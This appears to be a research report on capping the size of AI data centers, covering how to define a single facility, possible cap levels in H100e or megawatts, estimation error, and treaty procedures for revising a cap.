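A ceiling near a gigawatt would not achieve the goals of these proposals. A site with a million H100e could pass MIRI's training limit within minutes, so the ceiling would not help enforce it. At half its peak speed, the same site could reach Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP in under 12 days. Residents who object to noise, water use or higher electricity bills have no reason to wait until a site reaches a gigawatt, so opponents of data centers choose much lower thresholds.

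The ceiling would suit governments that accept training at today's scale but want to prevent the much larger sites planned for 2028. It could also serve as a temporary measure while they negotiate stricter rules. None of these proposals makes that case, so the ceiling's supporters would have to justify their number and draft the legal text. They could reuse some existing provisions, such as the unit of measurement in Executive Order 14110 or the inspection powers in the Senate bill.

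Critics haven't examined a gigawatt ceiling either. They cite lost tax revenue and China in arguing against a halt on nearly all construction, whereas a gigawatt ceiling would have affected only two running sites in December 2026. The debate over a 16-chip threshold is about clusters small enough to hide, and hiding is not a serious problem at a gigawatt. So the lack of a proposal doesn't mean experts considered a gigawatt ceiling and rejected it.

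A less prominent text might still contain a numerical limit on facility size, most likely *AI 2040: Plan A* or the Limits to AI Act. The Act is a proposal from the Center for the Advancement of the Steady State Economy, which opposes unlimited economic growth. In Resilience, Kirsten Stade presents it as a response both to the risk of losing control of AI and to the energy use, water use, pollution and noise of data centers. Together, these concerns could lead to a limit on the size of sites.

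## Where does one AI facility end and the next begin?

When Microsoft's part of the AI development in Abilene, Texas, opens fully in late 2027, the whole development should have about 2.73 million H100e. A regulator could count it as one facility of that size, or as two, with 1.71 million H100e for Microsoft and 1.02 million for OpenAI. If each building counted as a facility, OpenAI's part would be eight facilities with about 127,000 H100e each. A cap of one million H100e would therefore prohibit or allow OpenAI's part, depending on how the regulator defines a facility.

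Official texts can leave the boundaries of a facility undefined. The White House's July 2025 order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, defines a data center project as "a facility" with more than 100 MW of new load for AI. The industry has no common usage of "data center" either. According to Data Center Map's *About our Data*, one operator may market a campus of four buildings as a single data center, while another markets each building separately. The energy research firm Wood Mackenzie's dataset has records for both campuses and individual data centers, which often consist of one or two buildings, according to Scollard's *Data Center Dataset Schema and Definitions*.

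### Four ways to define a single facility

A test based on land counts neighboring properties as one facility. Senator Sanders's moratorium bill covers buildings and equipment on a single site or on "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites". Contiguous sites share a boundary, while adjacent sites may only be close to each other. "Otherwise connected" could include sites that share a power line, a private road or a fiber cable, but the bill doesn't specify which connections count.

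The bill also requires the buildings and equipment to be "owned or operated by the same entity", or by one that "controls, is controlled by, or is under the common control of that entity". This applies "regardless of whether the site is a single-occupant or multi-occupant facility", so an owner can't divide one building into several facilities by renting rooms to different customers. However, the clause covers both buildings and server racks, which often have different owners, and it doesn't specify whose ownership counts.

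A network test depends on the speed of the links between computers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 counted machines together if they were in a single data center and connected at over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), but it did not define a data center. MIRI's draft treaty, on the website If Anyone Builds It, sets its limit at 25 Gbit/s and adds up all the bandwidth between separate servers. This is very low, since one server with eight H100s typically has 3,200 Gbit/s of network capacity.

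MIRI's draft also has a joint-use test, which counts chips as one cluster if they are "networked to perform workloads together". The test sets no minimum network speed or maximum distance between chips, so the result depends on how people use them.

Under the Senate bill, sites count as one only if they meet both the land test and the ownership test. Under MIRI's draft, chips form a cluster if they are in the same place, have enough bandwidth between them, or work together. One of its examples is three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building. This broad definition suits MIRI's aim of finding every cluster above 16 H100e. In a facility cap, the same wording would probably count all of Google's data centers as one facility, because they almost certainly have more than 25 Gbit/s between them. A builder can avoid the Senate bill's definition more easily, because failing either test is enough.

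Epoch AI also uses both distance and ownership, but accepts a shared facility operator in place of a shared chip owner. It keeps one record for each site or campus, however many buildings there are, and separately notes how many of them are running. In its database, the "owner" is the company that owns the chips, which might not own or operate the buildings.

### The tests applied to real sites

SpaceXAI's properties around Memphis are hard to divide into separate facilities. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* lists four: Colossus 1, the main Colossus 2 site on Tulane Road in Memphis, a second converted warehouse in Southaven, Mississippi, and the Southaven power plant. Baxtel's *xAI* reports that SpaceX's prospectus lists the second warehouse as part of Colossus 2. Baxtel lists that warehouse as 0.38 miles (about 600 meters) from the Tulane Road site and Colossus 1 as 8.12 miles (13 km) away.

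The Southaven warehouse is adjacent to the Tulane Road site in the ordinary sense, but the two may not share a boundary, so a strict land test might split Colossus 2. Epoch AI gives one total for the site, but its construction notes allow a rough estimate of the parts. The first two clusters, with 556,000 H100e, were running by April 2026, when work on large coolers for the second building had only just begun. If that building is the one in Southaven, it has at most 919,000 of the site's 1.475 million H100e. An even split would leave two facilities of about 740,000 H100e each.

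Colossus 1 would stay separate under most land tests. It is also beyond Epoch AI's 10 km rule of thumb, though a 10-mile limit would include it and bring the total to 1.751 million H100e. An ownership test would join the two sites at any distance, because SpaceXAI owns the chips at both. A joint-use test could instead divide the computing capacity by customer. Measured AI's contract figures imply that Anthropic has about 520,000 H100e across the Memphis sites and Google about 280,000, which leaves at most 960,000 for SpaceXAI and its other customers.

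In Abilene, Oracle owns the chips that OpenAI uses, while Microsoft will own and use the chips in its part of the site. Crusoe is the developer of both parts. The two parts probably adjoin, in which case a test based on land would count them as one facility. A test based on the company that runs the buildings would do the same if Crusoe runs both, but a test based on chip ownership would count them as two. Epoch AI lists Microsoft's part separately, as the "Crusoe Abilene Expansion", although its definition would join neighboring buildings with the same facility operator.

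Google owns AI sites in several places in Nebraska and Iowa. Epoch AI's June 2026 list gives about 140,000 H100e for its Omaha site, 80,000 for Papillion, 160,000 for Council Bluffs, across the Missouri River in Iowa, and 130,000 for Lincoln, some 80 km southwest of Omaha. A land test would need a very large radius to count all four as one facility. Together they have about 510,000 H100e, and the list projects roughly 880,000 by October 2027.

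A colocation company rents space and power to customers, who usually bring their own computers. Epoch AI lists one such site, STACK Infrastructure's NVA02, at 61,000 H100e and doesn't name an owner or user of the chips. If ten tenants shared the site equally, each would have about 6,000 H100e.

The next table shows the largest facility each test would produce if applied alone to these sites. We assume that the Southaven warehouse counts as adjacent, that the two parts of Abilene adjoin and share an operator, and that NVA02 has ten equal tenants. For the network column, we also assume that owners link their own sites to each other at over 25 Gbit/s but not to a competitor's. For joint use, we assume that all of one user's chips work on one job.

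| Site, in thousands of H100e | Land | Building owner or operator | Chip owner | Network | Joint use | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memphis and Southaven | 1,475 | 1,751 | 1,751 | 1,751 | Up to 960 | At least 790 |
| Abilene, late 2027 | 2,730 | 2,730 | 1,710 | 1,710 | 1,710 | 1,020 |
| Google around Omaha | 160 | 510 | 510 | 510 | 510 | 350 |
| STACK NVA02 | 61 | 61 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 55 |

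The gap in Memphis is larger than the computing capacity of Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta, the fifth-largest site in the world. Counting by building owner or operator gives the highest or joint-highest figure in every row, but no test always gives the lowest. Counting by land gives the lowest figure for Google and the joint highest for Abilene, so each company would have reason to support a different definition.

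A cap on each building would favor campuses that spread their chips across several buildings. Colossus 1 has 276,000 H100e in one building, more than twice as many as any of OpenAI's eight buildings in Abilene. A cap of 200,000 H100e per building would prohibit Colossus 1 but allow OpenAI's campus, which is almost four times as large. An owner could avoid such a cap by putting up more buildings, so the rest of this section treats the campus as the smallest useful unit.

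### Ways around each test

#### A strip of land

If a cap applied only to contiguous land, a builder could sell a strip through the middle of a campus and claim to have two facilities. Adding adjacent land to the rule would make this harder, but builders could dispute how close counts as adjacent. Property lines are a poor guide to how close buildings are because campuses contain so much empty land. Epoch AI measured the Abilene campus at 3.5 square kilometers, of which the eight computer buildings occupy about 10%. Meta's Hyperion covers 11 square kilometers, so two buildings on that property could be much farther apart than Colossus 2 and the Southaven warehouse.

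A better rule would measure the distance between computer buildings and ignore who owns the land between them. A 10 km limit would stop companies from using a strip of land to split a campus, and would prevent most other boundary tricks. But on its own, it would also combine unrelated companies' facilities. Epoch AI found Amazon and Microsoft data centers in the same Ohio business park as Meta's Prometheus. Google's New Albany site, with about 210,000 H100e, could also be within 10 km of Prometheus. Including it would raise Meta's total from 770,000 to 980,000 H100e, and Meta might then have to abandon an expansion because of a competitor's chips.

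Distance rules also need a limit on chains of buildings. If each building only had to be within 10 km of the next, a string of them could stretch across a state and still count as one facility. The rule could prevent this by limiting the width of the whole group.

#### A shell company

SpaceXAI already uses separate companies for its properties. It bought the land on Tulane Road through an affiliate, CTC Properties, according to Baxtel. Another affiliate, MZX Tech, holds the air permit for the Southaven power plant, according to a Southern Environmental Law Center press release (2026) about its appeal against the permit. Earthjustice's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026) lists the same Palo Alto address for MZX Tech and xAI.

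The Senate bill's common-control clause would cover affiliates like these. Its drawbacks are mostly administrative, since inspectors would have to trace ownership through holding companies, sometimes in countries that keep company registers secret. Minority stakes and joint ventures would also need a rule, such as treating anyone with more than a quarter of the votes as having control.

#### A lease

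Leases are harder to deal with because the company that controls the chips really is different from the one that owns them. Anthropic, for example, uses all of Colossus 1 without owning any of it. An AI developer could also rent the two halves of a campus from unrelated companies, each of which owned the buildings and chips in its half.

Counting chips by user as well as by owner would solve this, but information about users is worse. The field guide to Epoch AI's database lists a chip owner for 86 of 96 sites and a user for only 71, with some entries marked as speculative. Inspectors would need to see confidential contracts. The boundary of a facility could also change without any construction. For example, if Anthropic gave up its capacity in Memphis and a company with chips next door took it over, the combined facility could immediately exceed the cap.

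#### A slower link

An owner could get around a network test by installing links just below the limit. Executive Order 14110 applied to networking of "over" 100 Gbit/s, so an owner might have claimed that several parallel links of exactly 100 Gbit/s did not qualify. MIRI prevents this by adding up the bandwidth of the links.

Even 25 Gbit/s is enough for some joint training. Suppose two halves of a campus train a model with a trillion weights, each stored in 16 bits:

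10¹² weights × 16 bits ÷ (25 × 10⁹ bits per second) = 640 seconds

The halves could exchange a full set of weights in about 11 minutes. Ordinary training needs exchanges far more often, but developers can let each half work alone for longer and accept some loss of efficiency. Lowering the limit further would also cover ordinary business traffic. Satellites can't measure a buried fiber cable, so enforcing any network test would require on-site inspectors.

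Joint use is even easier to conceal, because an operator can change a job in minutes. It is also unclear whether the phrase "perform workloads together" covers some cases, such as when chips in one half of a campus generate practice problems for a model training in the other half. A rule could cover all chips that are able to work together, whether or not they do, but it would then be a network test again.

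### How air-pollution law defines a single plant

American regulators have had to decide what counts as one plant for decades. Under the Clean Air Act, a large polluter is a "major source" and needs a stricter permit than a minor one, so companies can benefit from dividing a plant on paper. The US Environmental Protection Agency, or EPA, counts activities as one source only if they meet three conditions:

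- they are under common control;
- they are on contiguous or adjacent properties;
- they belong to the same major industry group in the government's standard classification.

The first two resemble the Senate bill's tests. The third keeps unrelated businesses apart, but it can also separate a data center from the power plant that serves it. Earthjustice argues that a power plant built only to supply an adjacent data center is a "support facility", which would let regulators count the two together.

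Much of the difficulty in deciding where one facility ends has come from the word "adjacent." EPA's *Single Source Determination*, a list of individual rulings, begins in April 1980 with two facilities on adjacent properties that had the same owners. EPA later also considered whether sites depended on each other, which it called functional interrelatedness. In *Summit Petroleum v. EPA* (2012), a federal appeals court rejected that approach for a Michigan gas plant and wells scattered over about 43 square miles, holding that "adjacent" meant physically close. EPA's *Source Determination for Certain Emission Units* (2015) acknowledged that challenges to the agency's guidance had created uncertainty for companies and regulators.

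EPA then adopted a numerical rule for oil and gas. Equipment under common control is one source if it is on the same site, or on sites that share equipment and are within a quarter of a mile of each other (EPA 2016 fact sheet). The law firm Pillsbury explains that oil and gas fields are particularly hard to divide because they cover large areas and the operator often doesn't own the land.

For all other industries, *Interpreting "Adjacent" for New Source Review and Title V Source Determinations* (Idsal, 2019), a memo from EPA's acting head of air policy, dropped functional interrelatedness and kept only physical proximity. The National Tribal Air Association's *Fact Sheet on EPA's Interpreting "Adjacent" for New Source Review* (2018) had warned that a draft of this change would lead companies to separate their sources, classify them as minor and avoid pollution controls.

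The quarter-mile rule would count Colossus 2 as two facilities because the Southaven warehouse is 0.38 miles from the Tulane Road site, even though the two have the same owner and SpaceX treats them as one. A fixed distance makes a rule predictable, but the distance has to suit the industry.

#### Data centers and split permits

Data centers with their own power plants have revived these arguments. WilmerHale's *Islanded, But Not Unregulated or Unchallenged* (2026), a law firm alert, describes a dispute over two data center campuses in San Antonio. Three environmental groups gave notice in July 2026 that they would sue the developers, Vantage and VoltaGrid. The groups allege that the companies split data centers and gas plants among several minor permits instead of obtaining one major permit, which would have required public hearings and stricter controls. Texas Public Radio (2026) reports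 that the projects include 151 backup diesel generators and gas plants with 423 MW of primary capacity, and notes that such a notice does not establish a violation.

The practice may be common. One of the groups, the Environmental Integrity Project, concluded that data centers across the country had followed the same strategy, according to Inside Climate News' *Environmental Groups Contest Texas Data Centers’ Air Pollution*. The Texas Tribune reports that dozens of Texas data centers have minor permits, which are more typical of dry cleaners and auto body shops. Stargate's developers in Abilene also started with minor permits, despite the site's size.

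Regulators sometimes let companies treat nearby sites as separate facilities. EPA's online guidance for data center developers includes advice on how to keep emissions from nearby sites under common control from being counted together, according to Gibson Dunn's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource for Data Centers*. The Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality wrote to Brent Mayo, an xAI vice president, about turbines in Southaven. Its *Determination on Portable Gas-Fired Combustion Turbines* (2025) called the plant a "separate standalone" project of MZX Tech. Earthjustice's notice names Mayo as MZX Tech's manager.

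A facility cap would give companies a stronger incentive to split sites than the Clean Air Act does. Under the Act, a company whose sites are counted as one can usually still build, with better controls and after a longer review, whereas a cap would prohibit the larger site altogether. The regulator might also have less reason to check companies' claims closely, because a government that wanted to stay ahead in AI could benefit from accepting claims by its own companies. An international cap would therefore need to define a facility in a way that other governments could check for themselves.

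### A workable definition

The most workable definition starts with distance, which outsiders can check, and then uses control to separate unrelated neighbors. AI buildings would count as one facility if they were within 10 km of each other and met at least one further condition:

- the same company, including its affiliates, owns or operates the chips;
- the same company has the right to use chips in both places;
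- a direct network link joins the computers.

Neighboring buildings would count together by default, and owners who wanted separate treatment would have to prove that none of the three conditions applied. Otherwise, foreign inspectors would have to discover secret contracts and buried cables. Sites would not count together just because their buildings share an owner or operator, since a landlord who rents space to competing companies cannot normally train a model on their chips.

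Under this definition, Colossus 2 would be one facility of 1.475 million H100e, including the Southaven warehouse regardless of which affiliate owned it. Colossus 1 would be a separate facility. The two parts of Abilene would count as separate facilities of 1.02 and 1.71 million H100e, as long as they had no common user and no direct link. Each tenant at a colocation site would count separately, and if a tenant rented more space, the additional chips would count toward its total. In New Albany, Meta's chips would count separately from those of its neighbors.

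The main drawback is that inspectors would need access to contracts and networks. Companies regard both as confidential, and a military customer would probably refuse. Exempting small users, such as those with less than a tenth of the cap at a site, could reduce the burden. Without inspections, governments could use distance alone, though this would sometimes count unrelated companies as one facility.

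Some results would remain arbitrary. A 10 km limit would count Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 separately, and a 10-mile limit would combine them, though nothing important changes between those distances. A signal crosses 10 km of fiber in about 0.05 milliseconds, so the limit has no technical basis. Google's four sites around Omaha would count separately even if Google used them together. A developer could also train one model across campuses in different states, as Amazon's three-state Project Rainier might allow, without any campus exceeding the cap.

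Neighboring competitors pose a different problem in a treaty between governments, because a government could order two companies to connect their sites. This could happen at Abilene even if Microsoft and OpenAI have good reason to keep their chips there unconnected. If the treaty's parties worried about this more than they wanted to protect separate tenants, they would have to count everything within 10 km together, and Abilene would be a single facility of 2.73 million H100e.

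## Where could a cap be set relative to the sites that exist?

In December 2026, a cap of 1.1 million H100e would have put only one running site, Colossus 2, over the limit. A cap of 100,000 H100e would have put about 30 over, yet a developer could still have repeated the Grok 4 training run at a permitted site in about five months. Governments could choose a cap based on the training it allows, what inspectors can find, or how few owners would have to change anything, and these approaches lead to very different numbers.

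### Sites above each level

The table below compares five levels for a cap. The 16 H100e level comes from MIRI's draft treaty, and the 20 MW level comes from the Senate moratorium bill. The largest site in September 2024 had 100,000 H100e. Colossus 2 had 1.1 million H100e and a little under 1 GW of IT power from June until late November 2026, so that level has two rows, one for computing capacity and one for power. The largest sites now under construction are Stargate New Mexico by computing capacity, at 5.1 million H100e, and Fairwater Wisconsin by power, at 2.3 GW.

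The counts for the three lowest levels come from Epoch AI's June 2026 list of 56 sites, 39 of which were running at the time. They include later corrections for Prometheus, Alibaba's Zhangbei site in China, and Lake Mariner, which Anthropic uses. The counts of running sites for the higher levels come from the late November ranking, when Epoch AI tracked 99 sites. The last column also uses later projections of finished size. The 87% is a share of computing capacity, while the 8% and 15% are shares of IT power.

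| Cap | Running sites above it | Their share of tracked capacity | Sites above it when finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100e | 39 of 39 | 100% | 56 of 56 |
| 20 MW | 39 of 39 | 100% | 56 of 56 |
| 100,000 H100e | 23 of 39 | 87% | 45 of 56 |
| 1.1 million H100e | 1 | 8% | 15 |
| 1 GW of IT power | 2 | 15% | 9 |
| 5.1 million H100e or 2.3 GW | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The number of running sites above 100,000 H100e has probably grown to about 30 since June. Lake Mariner went from 59,000 to 293,000 at the end of October, and two Meta sites that Epoch AI has since added, Los Lunas and Aiken, have 134,000 and 147,000. Four others were due to reach 100,000 by mid-August.

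The smallest sites would exceed a 20 MW cap only if the cap counted cooling. xAI rents part of a building in Atlanta with 17.3 MW of IT power, according to Globaia's copy of the dataset. With cooling, that is about 24 MW, at the usual ratio of 1.4 between total and IT power.

These counts leave out every site that Epoch AI has not found or does not look for. Its data covered about 26% of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2026 and, by Epoch AI's estimate, 45% in November. The true number of sites above 16 H100e must be far higher than the count, since a single modern Nvidia rack exceeds that limit. The count at 1.1 million H100e is much more reliable because sites of that size are hard to miss.

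A cap of 1.1 million H100e would mainly affect construction. Globaia's copy lists 64 million H100e for all tracked sites at full size, and about two-thirds of that is at the 15 sites that would exceed the cap when finished. Limiting each of them to 1.1 million would remove about two-fifths of the planned total, unless the owners built the rest elsewhere, which a facility cap allows. A cap of 1 GW would affect six fewer sites. Most of those six would exceed 1.1 million H100e with less than a gigawatt.

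### The largest training run at each level

The amount of training that a cap allows depends on how long a developer is willing to wait. The calculation below assumes a run of 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the H100's 16-bit speed of 990 trillion operations per second, and chips that achieve 40% of that speed:

FLOP in 100 days = H100e × 990 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶

Each H100e therefore contributes about 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. The next table compares the results with the estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4. For the 20 MW cap, the table uses 17,000 to 20,000 H100e, based on the assumptions that the limit includes cooling and the site uses the same chips as Colossus 2.

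| Cap | Largest 100-day run (FLOP) | Compared with Grok 4 | Time to repeat Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100e | 5.5 × 10²² | 0.01% | 2,500 years |
| 20 MW | 5.8–6.8 × 10²⁵ | 12–14% | 2.0–2.4 years |
| 100,000 H100e | 3.4 × 10²⁶ | 68% | 146 days |
| 1.1 million H100e | 3.8 × 10²⁷ | 7.5 times | 13 days |
| 5.1 million H100e | 1.7 × 10²⁸ | 35 times | 3 days |

These figures are cautious, because a developer who trained in 8-bit format at half of peak speed would get 2.5 times as much computation from the same chips. The site with 100,000 H100e could then perform 8.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. But tenants often share a site, so few sites would devote every chip to one run for that long.

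### Choosing a level by danger

Governments that want to prevent dangerous training would first decide which runs are too large, then work back to the size of site that could complete one in 100 days. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* reasons in a similar way when it proposes a moratorium on AI development above a set amount of compute. With the assumptions above, the limits on training that others have proposed translate into these facility caps:

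| Largest acceptable run | Facility cap |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI's prohibition) | 290 H100e |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (a repeat of Grok 4) | 146,000 H100e |
| 10²⁷ FLOP (Aguirre's limit) | 292,000 H100e |

MIRI sets its threshold below 290 because it wants an undeclared cluster to need years, not 100 days, to reach the limit. Even the highest figure in the table is about a quarter the size of a million-chip site. Anyone defending a gigawatt cap on grounds of danger would have to argue that training runs up to about eight times the size of Grok 4's are acceptable and that much larger ones are not. That position is possible, but no experiment has yet shown that danger begins at that size.

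The best argument against this approach is that the size of a site is a poor guide to the size of a training run. A developer with five sites of 100,000 H100e each could link them, accept some loss of efficiency and train a model that no single site could finish in 100 days. A company can also make a finished model more capable by giving it more computing time for each problem, and this work divides easily among sites. A low facility cap would slow dangerous training only if governments also monitored what developers did across their sites.

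### Choosing a level by detectability

A cap that inspectors cannot check mostly constrains owners who would have complied anyway. Outside analysts have trouble finding sites below about 100 MW, and MIRI thinks owners would struggle to hide more than 100,000 H100e. These two thresholds are roughly the same with today's chips. Running 100,000 H100e takes about 84 MW with the chips at Colossus 2 and 210 MW with those at Huawei's Horinger site.

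Zhangbei shows what outsiders can and cannot see. In December 2025, analysts noticed snow in the fan openings of some new chillers there and concluded that those units were not yet running, because warm air would have melted it. They could not see the chips. The June list put the site at 130,000 H100e. By September the dataset listed about 213,000 of Nvidia's much slower H20 chips there, for a total of 32,000 H100e on 169 MW. The estimate had gone from 30% above a cap of 100,000 H100e to less than a third of it, although the site itself had not changed.

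Better chips will also make a site of any given computing capacity harder to find, because it will need less power. With the chips that Epoch AI expects at Stargate New Mexico in 2028, 100,000 H100e would need only 34 MW. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects 141,000 H100e and 351 MW at Horinger in early 2028, and at that ratio 100,000 H100e would need about 250 MW. A cap of 100,000 H100e would therefore become much harder to enforce against owners of the best chips but remain easy to enforce against Huawei.

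A more basic weakness of this approach is that how easy a site is to find doesn't determine how dangerous it is. If a cluster of 1,000 H100e could do serious harm, a cap of 100,000 would not prevent it, however well inspectors enforced the cap. Detectability is a sound reason not to set a cap below a certain level without declarations and inspections, but a poor reason for choosing that level.

### Choosing a level by acceptability

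Owners and their governments will resist a cap less if it doesn't affect their existing sites. A cap of 1.1 million H100e would require SpaceXAI to switch off or move about 375,000 H100e at Colossus 2, and no other running site would have to change. A cap of 100,000 H100e would have removed about 55% of the tracked computing capacity in June, even if owners had kept 100,000 at each larger site.

A cap could also be set between these levels, at 300,000 H100e, where a 100-day run would reach about 10²⁷ FLOP, Aguirre's limit. About nine running sites would be above that cap. Six of them are in Epoch AI's late November rankings: Colossus 2, Abilene, New Carlisle, Prometheus, Fairwater Atlanta and Google's site in Pryor, Oklahoma. The others are probably Fairwater Wisconsin, Amazon's Madison site in Mississippi and DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia. Their owners are a much smaller group to negotiate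 with than the owners of 30 sites, though they include most of the largest American AI companies.

The most acceptable cap may achieve nothing. A cap of 5.1 million H100e would require no site in Epoch AI's data to change, and would allow training runs 35 times the size of Grok 4's. It would affect only campuses like the one OpenAI has announced in Ohio. Even a cap of 1.1 million would be easy to accept only for owners with no larger site under way, and 15 sites are due to exceed it.

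The figure for "today's maximum" also changes. Epoch AI raised its figure for Colossus 2 by a third at the end of November 2026. Planned sizes change too. In June, the largest planned site on the list was Hyperion, at 3.7 million H100e. A treaty that had adopted that number as a generous cap would now block four projects: New Mexico, Shackelford, Fairwater Wisconsin and Hyperion itself, whose projection has since risen to 4.14 million. Negotiators who want to freeze sites at their present size would need to write a number into the treaty, along with the date of the estimate behind it.

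Of the levels in the first table, only 100,000 H100e would keep training near today's scale and is large enough, with today's chips, for outsiders to check, but it would also be very disruptive. A cap of 1.1 million would require little change at sites already operating and would stop most of the growth planned for 2028, but it would allow training runs much larger than Grok 4's.

### Why a fixed cap loosens over time

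Better data and algorithms can let a site train better models every year without adding chips. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) makes the same point about limits on training runs, under which AI would continue to improve even if the limit were below the amount of computation that developers commonly use. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given result every year, then after three years a site with 100,000 H100e could do what takes 800,000 today. The true rate is uncertain, and a treaty might slow it by restricting research, but a cap in H100e would not adjust for it.

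Longer runs have a similar effect. If the owner of that site trained for a year instead of 100 days, the run would reach 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is two and a half times the compute used to train Grok 4 and above Aguirre's limit. A developer who commits to a year-long run cannot easily adopt better methods that appear halfway through. But competitors under the same cap would be no faster, so training for longer would be less of a disadvantage than it is now.

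A cap in megawatts also allows more computing power as chips become more efficient. One gigawatt can support about 1.2 million H100e with the chips at Colossus 2 and would support 2.9 million with those expected in New Mexico. With the same change in chips, a 20 MW limit that includes cooling would go from allowing 17,000–20,000 H100e to allowing 42,000–49,000.

If efficiency doubles every two years, the parties would have to lower a megawatt cap by almost 30% a year to hold computing capacity steady. A cap of 1,000 MW would fall to about 700 MW after one year and 500 MW after two. An owner at the limit would then have to replace older chips or switch some off each year. A cap in H100e would not need these yearly cuts, but inspectors would have to know which chips were in the facility.

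### Estimates close to the line

One in five IT power estimates is off by more than a factor of 1.4. If errors in either direction are equally likely, an estimate has to reach 1,400 MW before inspectors can be 90% sure that a site exceeds 1 GW. Colossus 2, at 1,246 MW, and New Carlisle, at 1,037 MW, both fall short of that threshold. At present, satellite images and permits alone could not prove that any site in the world was breaking a one-gigawatt cap.

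Epoch AI uses an uncertainty factor of 1.3 for the computing capacity of record-holders. With that margin, a site clearly exceeds 1.1 million H100e only if its estimate is at least 1.43 million, and Colossus 2 is barely above that. At a cap of 100,000, estimates between 77,000 and 130,000 are too uncertain to show whether a site exceeds the cap. Eight of the 39 sites running in June were in that range, five with estimates below the cap and three with estimates above it.

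Large sites also grow in steps, so an owner can cross the whole zone at once. Lake Mariner went from 59% of a 100,000 cap to almost three times the cap in a single update. Inspectors who tracked only its operational capacity would have had no warning, although construction work could have alerted them. Projections of finished size can also be wrong. On 30 October, Epoch AI cut its figure for Cedar Rapids from 3.67 million to 2.25 million H100e after changing its view of which chips the site would use.

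Governments could allow for these errors by setting one threshold for inspections and a higher one for penalties. Under a one-gigawatt cap, any site with an outside estimate above 714 MW would have to admit inspectors, who could count chips and read power meters. In late November, only Colossus 2, New Carlisle and Abilene would have been subject to inspection. Under a 100,000 cap, the same approach with a factor of 1.3 would have added five sites in June to the 23 already over the cap. Because inspections would settle most doubtful cases, the extra work seems small compared with the risk of accusing a government based on a satellite image.

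The parties could also build a safety margin into the cap. If they considered 292,000 H100e the most any site should have, and could rely only on outside estimates, they might set the limit at 225,000. The margin protects against undetected violations but takes capacity away from honest owners, so it makes sense only if inspectors cannot get inside the sites.

### Raising, lowering or lifting a cap

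A treaty needs a procedure for revising its cap because the effect of any given number changes over time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes lifting a global halt once humanity has "justified confidence" that advanced AI would not cause a catastrophe. Governments could argue for years about whether humanity had reached that point.

Finke looks for practical conditions for ending a treaty. The paper assumes that NATO members and China have signed a treaty limiting the computation in each training run, but most of its reasoning also applies to a cap on sites. It reviews earlier agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. None lists criteria for ending the agreement once it has achieved its purpose. Most instead cover what happens when a party wants to leave early.

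Finke grades possible conditions for relaxing a limit by four standards. A condition is accurate if it reflects the real level of danger, even when companies try to game it, and verifiable if all parties can tell whether it has been met. The other two standards are sovereignty, meaning how much freedom the condition leaves each government, and whether it has worked in earlier treaties. Finke gives accuracy the most weight, followed by sovereignty.

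| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all parties must agree) | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
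| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A condition to be specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Preparedness covers safety research and society's ability to cope with powerful AI. It scores highest on accuracy, but experts have not agreed on how to measure it. One option is to require a capable model that withstands determined attempts to make it produce harmful output. Finke describes a test in which attackers spent 3,000 hours on a system and none succeeded in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. This requirement would therefore have to specify who attacks the system and for how long.

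Incidents are easier to count, but a year without them under a cap would be weak evidence that larger sites were safe, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause incidents deliberately. A fixed time limit is the simplest condition, but developers could prepare for it to expire. They could finish the buildings, substations and power plants for a much larger campus, then install the chips as soon as the treaty ended.

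Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties had not agreed on conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. This follows the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose parties committed to research before they knew which measures to take. Finke's restrictions, however, would apply from the start.

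Five years is too long to leave a facility cap in megawatts unchanged. At the recent rate of improvement in chips, a one-gigawatt site would have nearly six times as much computing capacity after five years. Finke's plan also concentrates on relaxing the limit, whereas a facility cap would need tightening just to keep the same effect. It would be better for a technical body to update the megawatt limit every year with a formula in the treaty, while any increase in permitted computing capacity would need the parties' agreement on safety. Adjusting for better algorithms is harder because data sheets don't list their progress, so the parties would probably have to make that decision too.

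The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the closest precedent for a cap on physical size. It limited the displacement of warships and the diameter of their guns, including on ships not yet built. It was to last at least about 14 years, and a party could then end it with two years' notice. Several parties violated its terms or its spirit before Japan gave notice. Finke still regards it as a relative success, and would leave a right to withdraw early out of an AI treaty if every country able to develop frontier AI had signed.

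If some had not, Finke would let a party withdraw with four months' notice, which is short for a treaty (the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study). Finke chose four months because the fastest builder of a large AI site needed about that long, so the parties could leave before an outsider caught up. But that site, Colossus 1, started with only 35 MW in an existing building, and Colossus 2 took more than a year to get near a gigawatt. A government that left a facility cap would usually have to build before it could exceed the cap, while one that left a training limit could start a larger run the day its notice ended. The building time would give the other parties many more months of warning, provided that the treaty had also kept the government from preparing empty buildings.

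## How should a cap treat data centers under construction?

In November 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you*, a map based on Epoch AI's data, listed 20 large AI sites that were under construction with nothing running yet. Another 76 were at least partly running, and many of those were still growing. A cap on facility size needs a rule for unfinished work, and the choice of rule can matter as much as the level of the cap. If a cap of one million H100e took effect on 1 January 2027, four of the largest American projects could end up with a combined 2 million to 8.9 million H100e, depending on how much their owners were allowed to finish.

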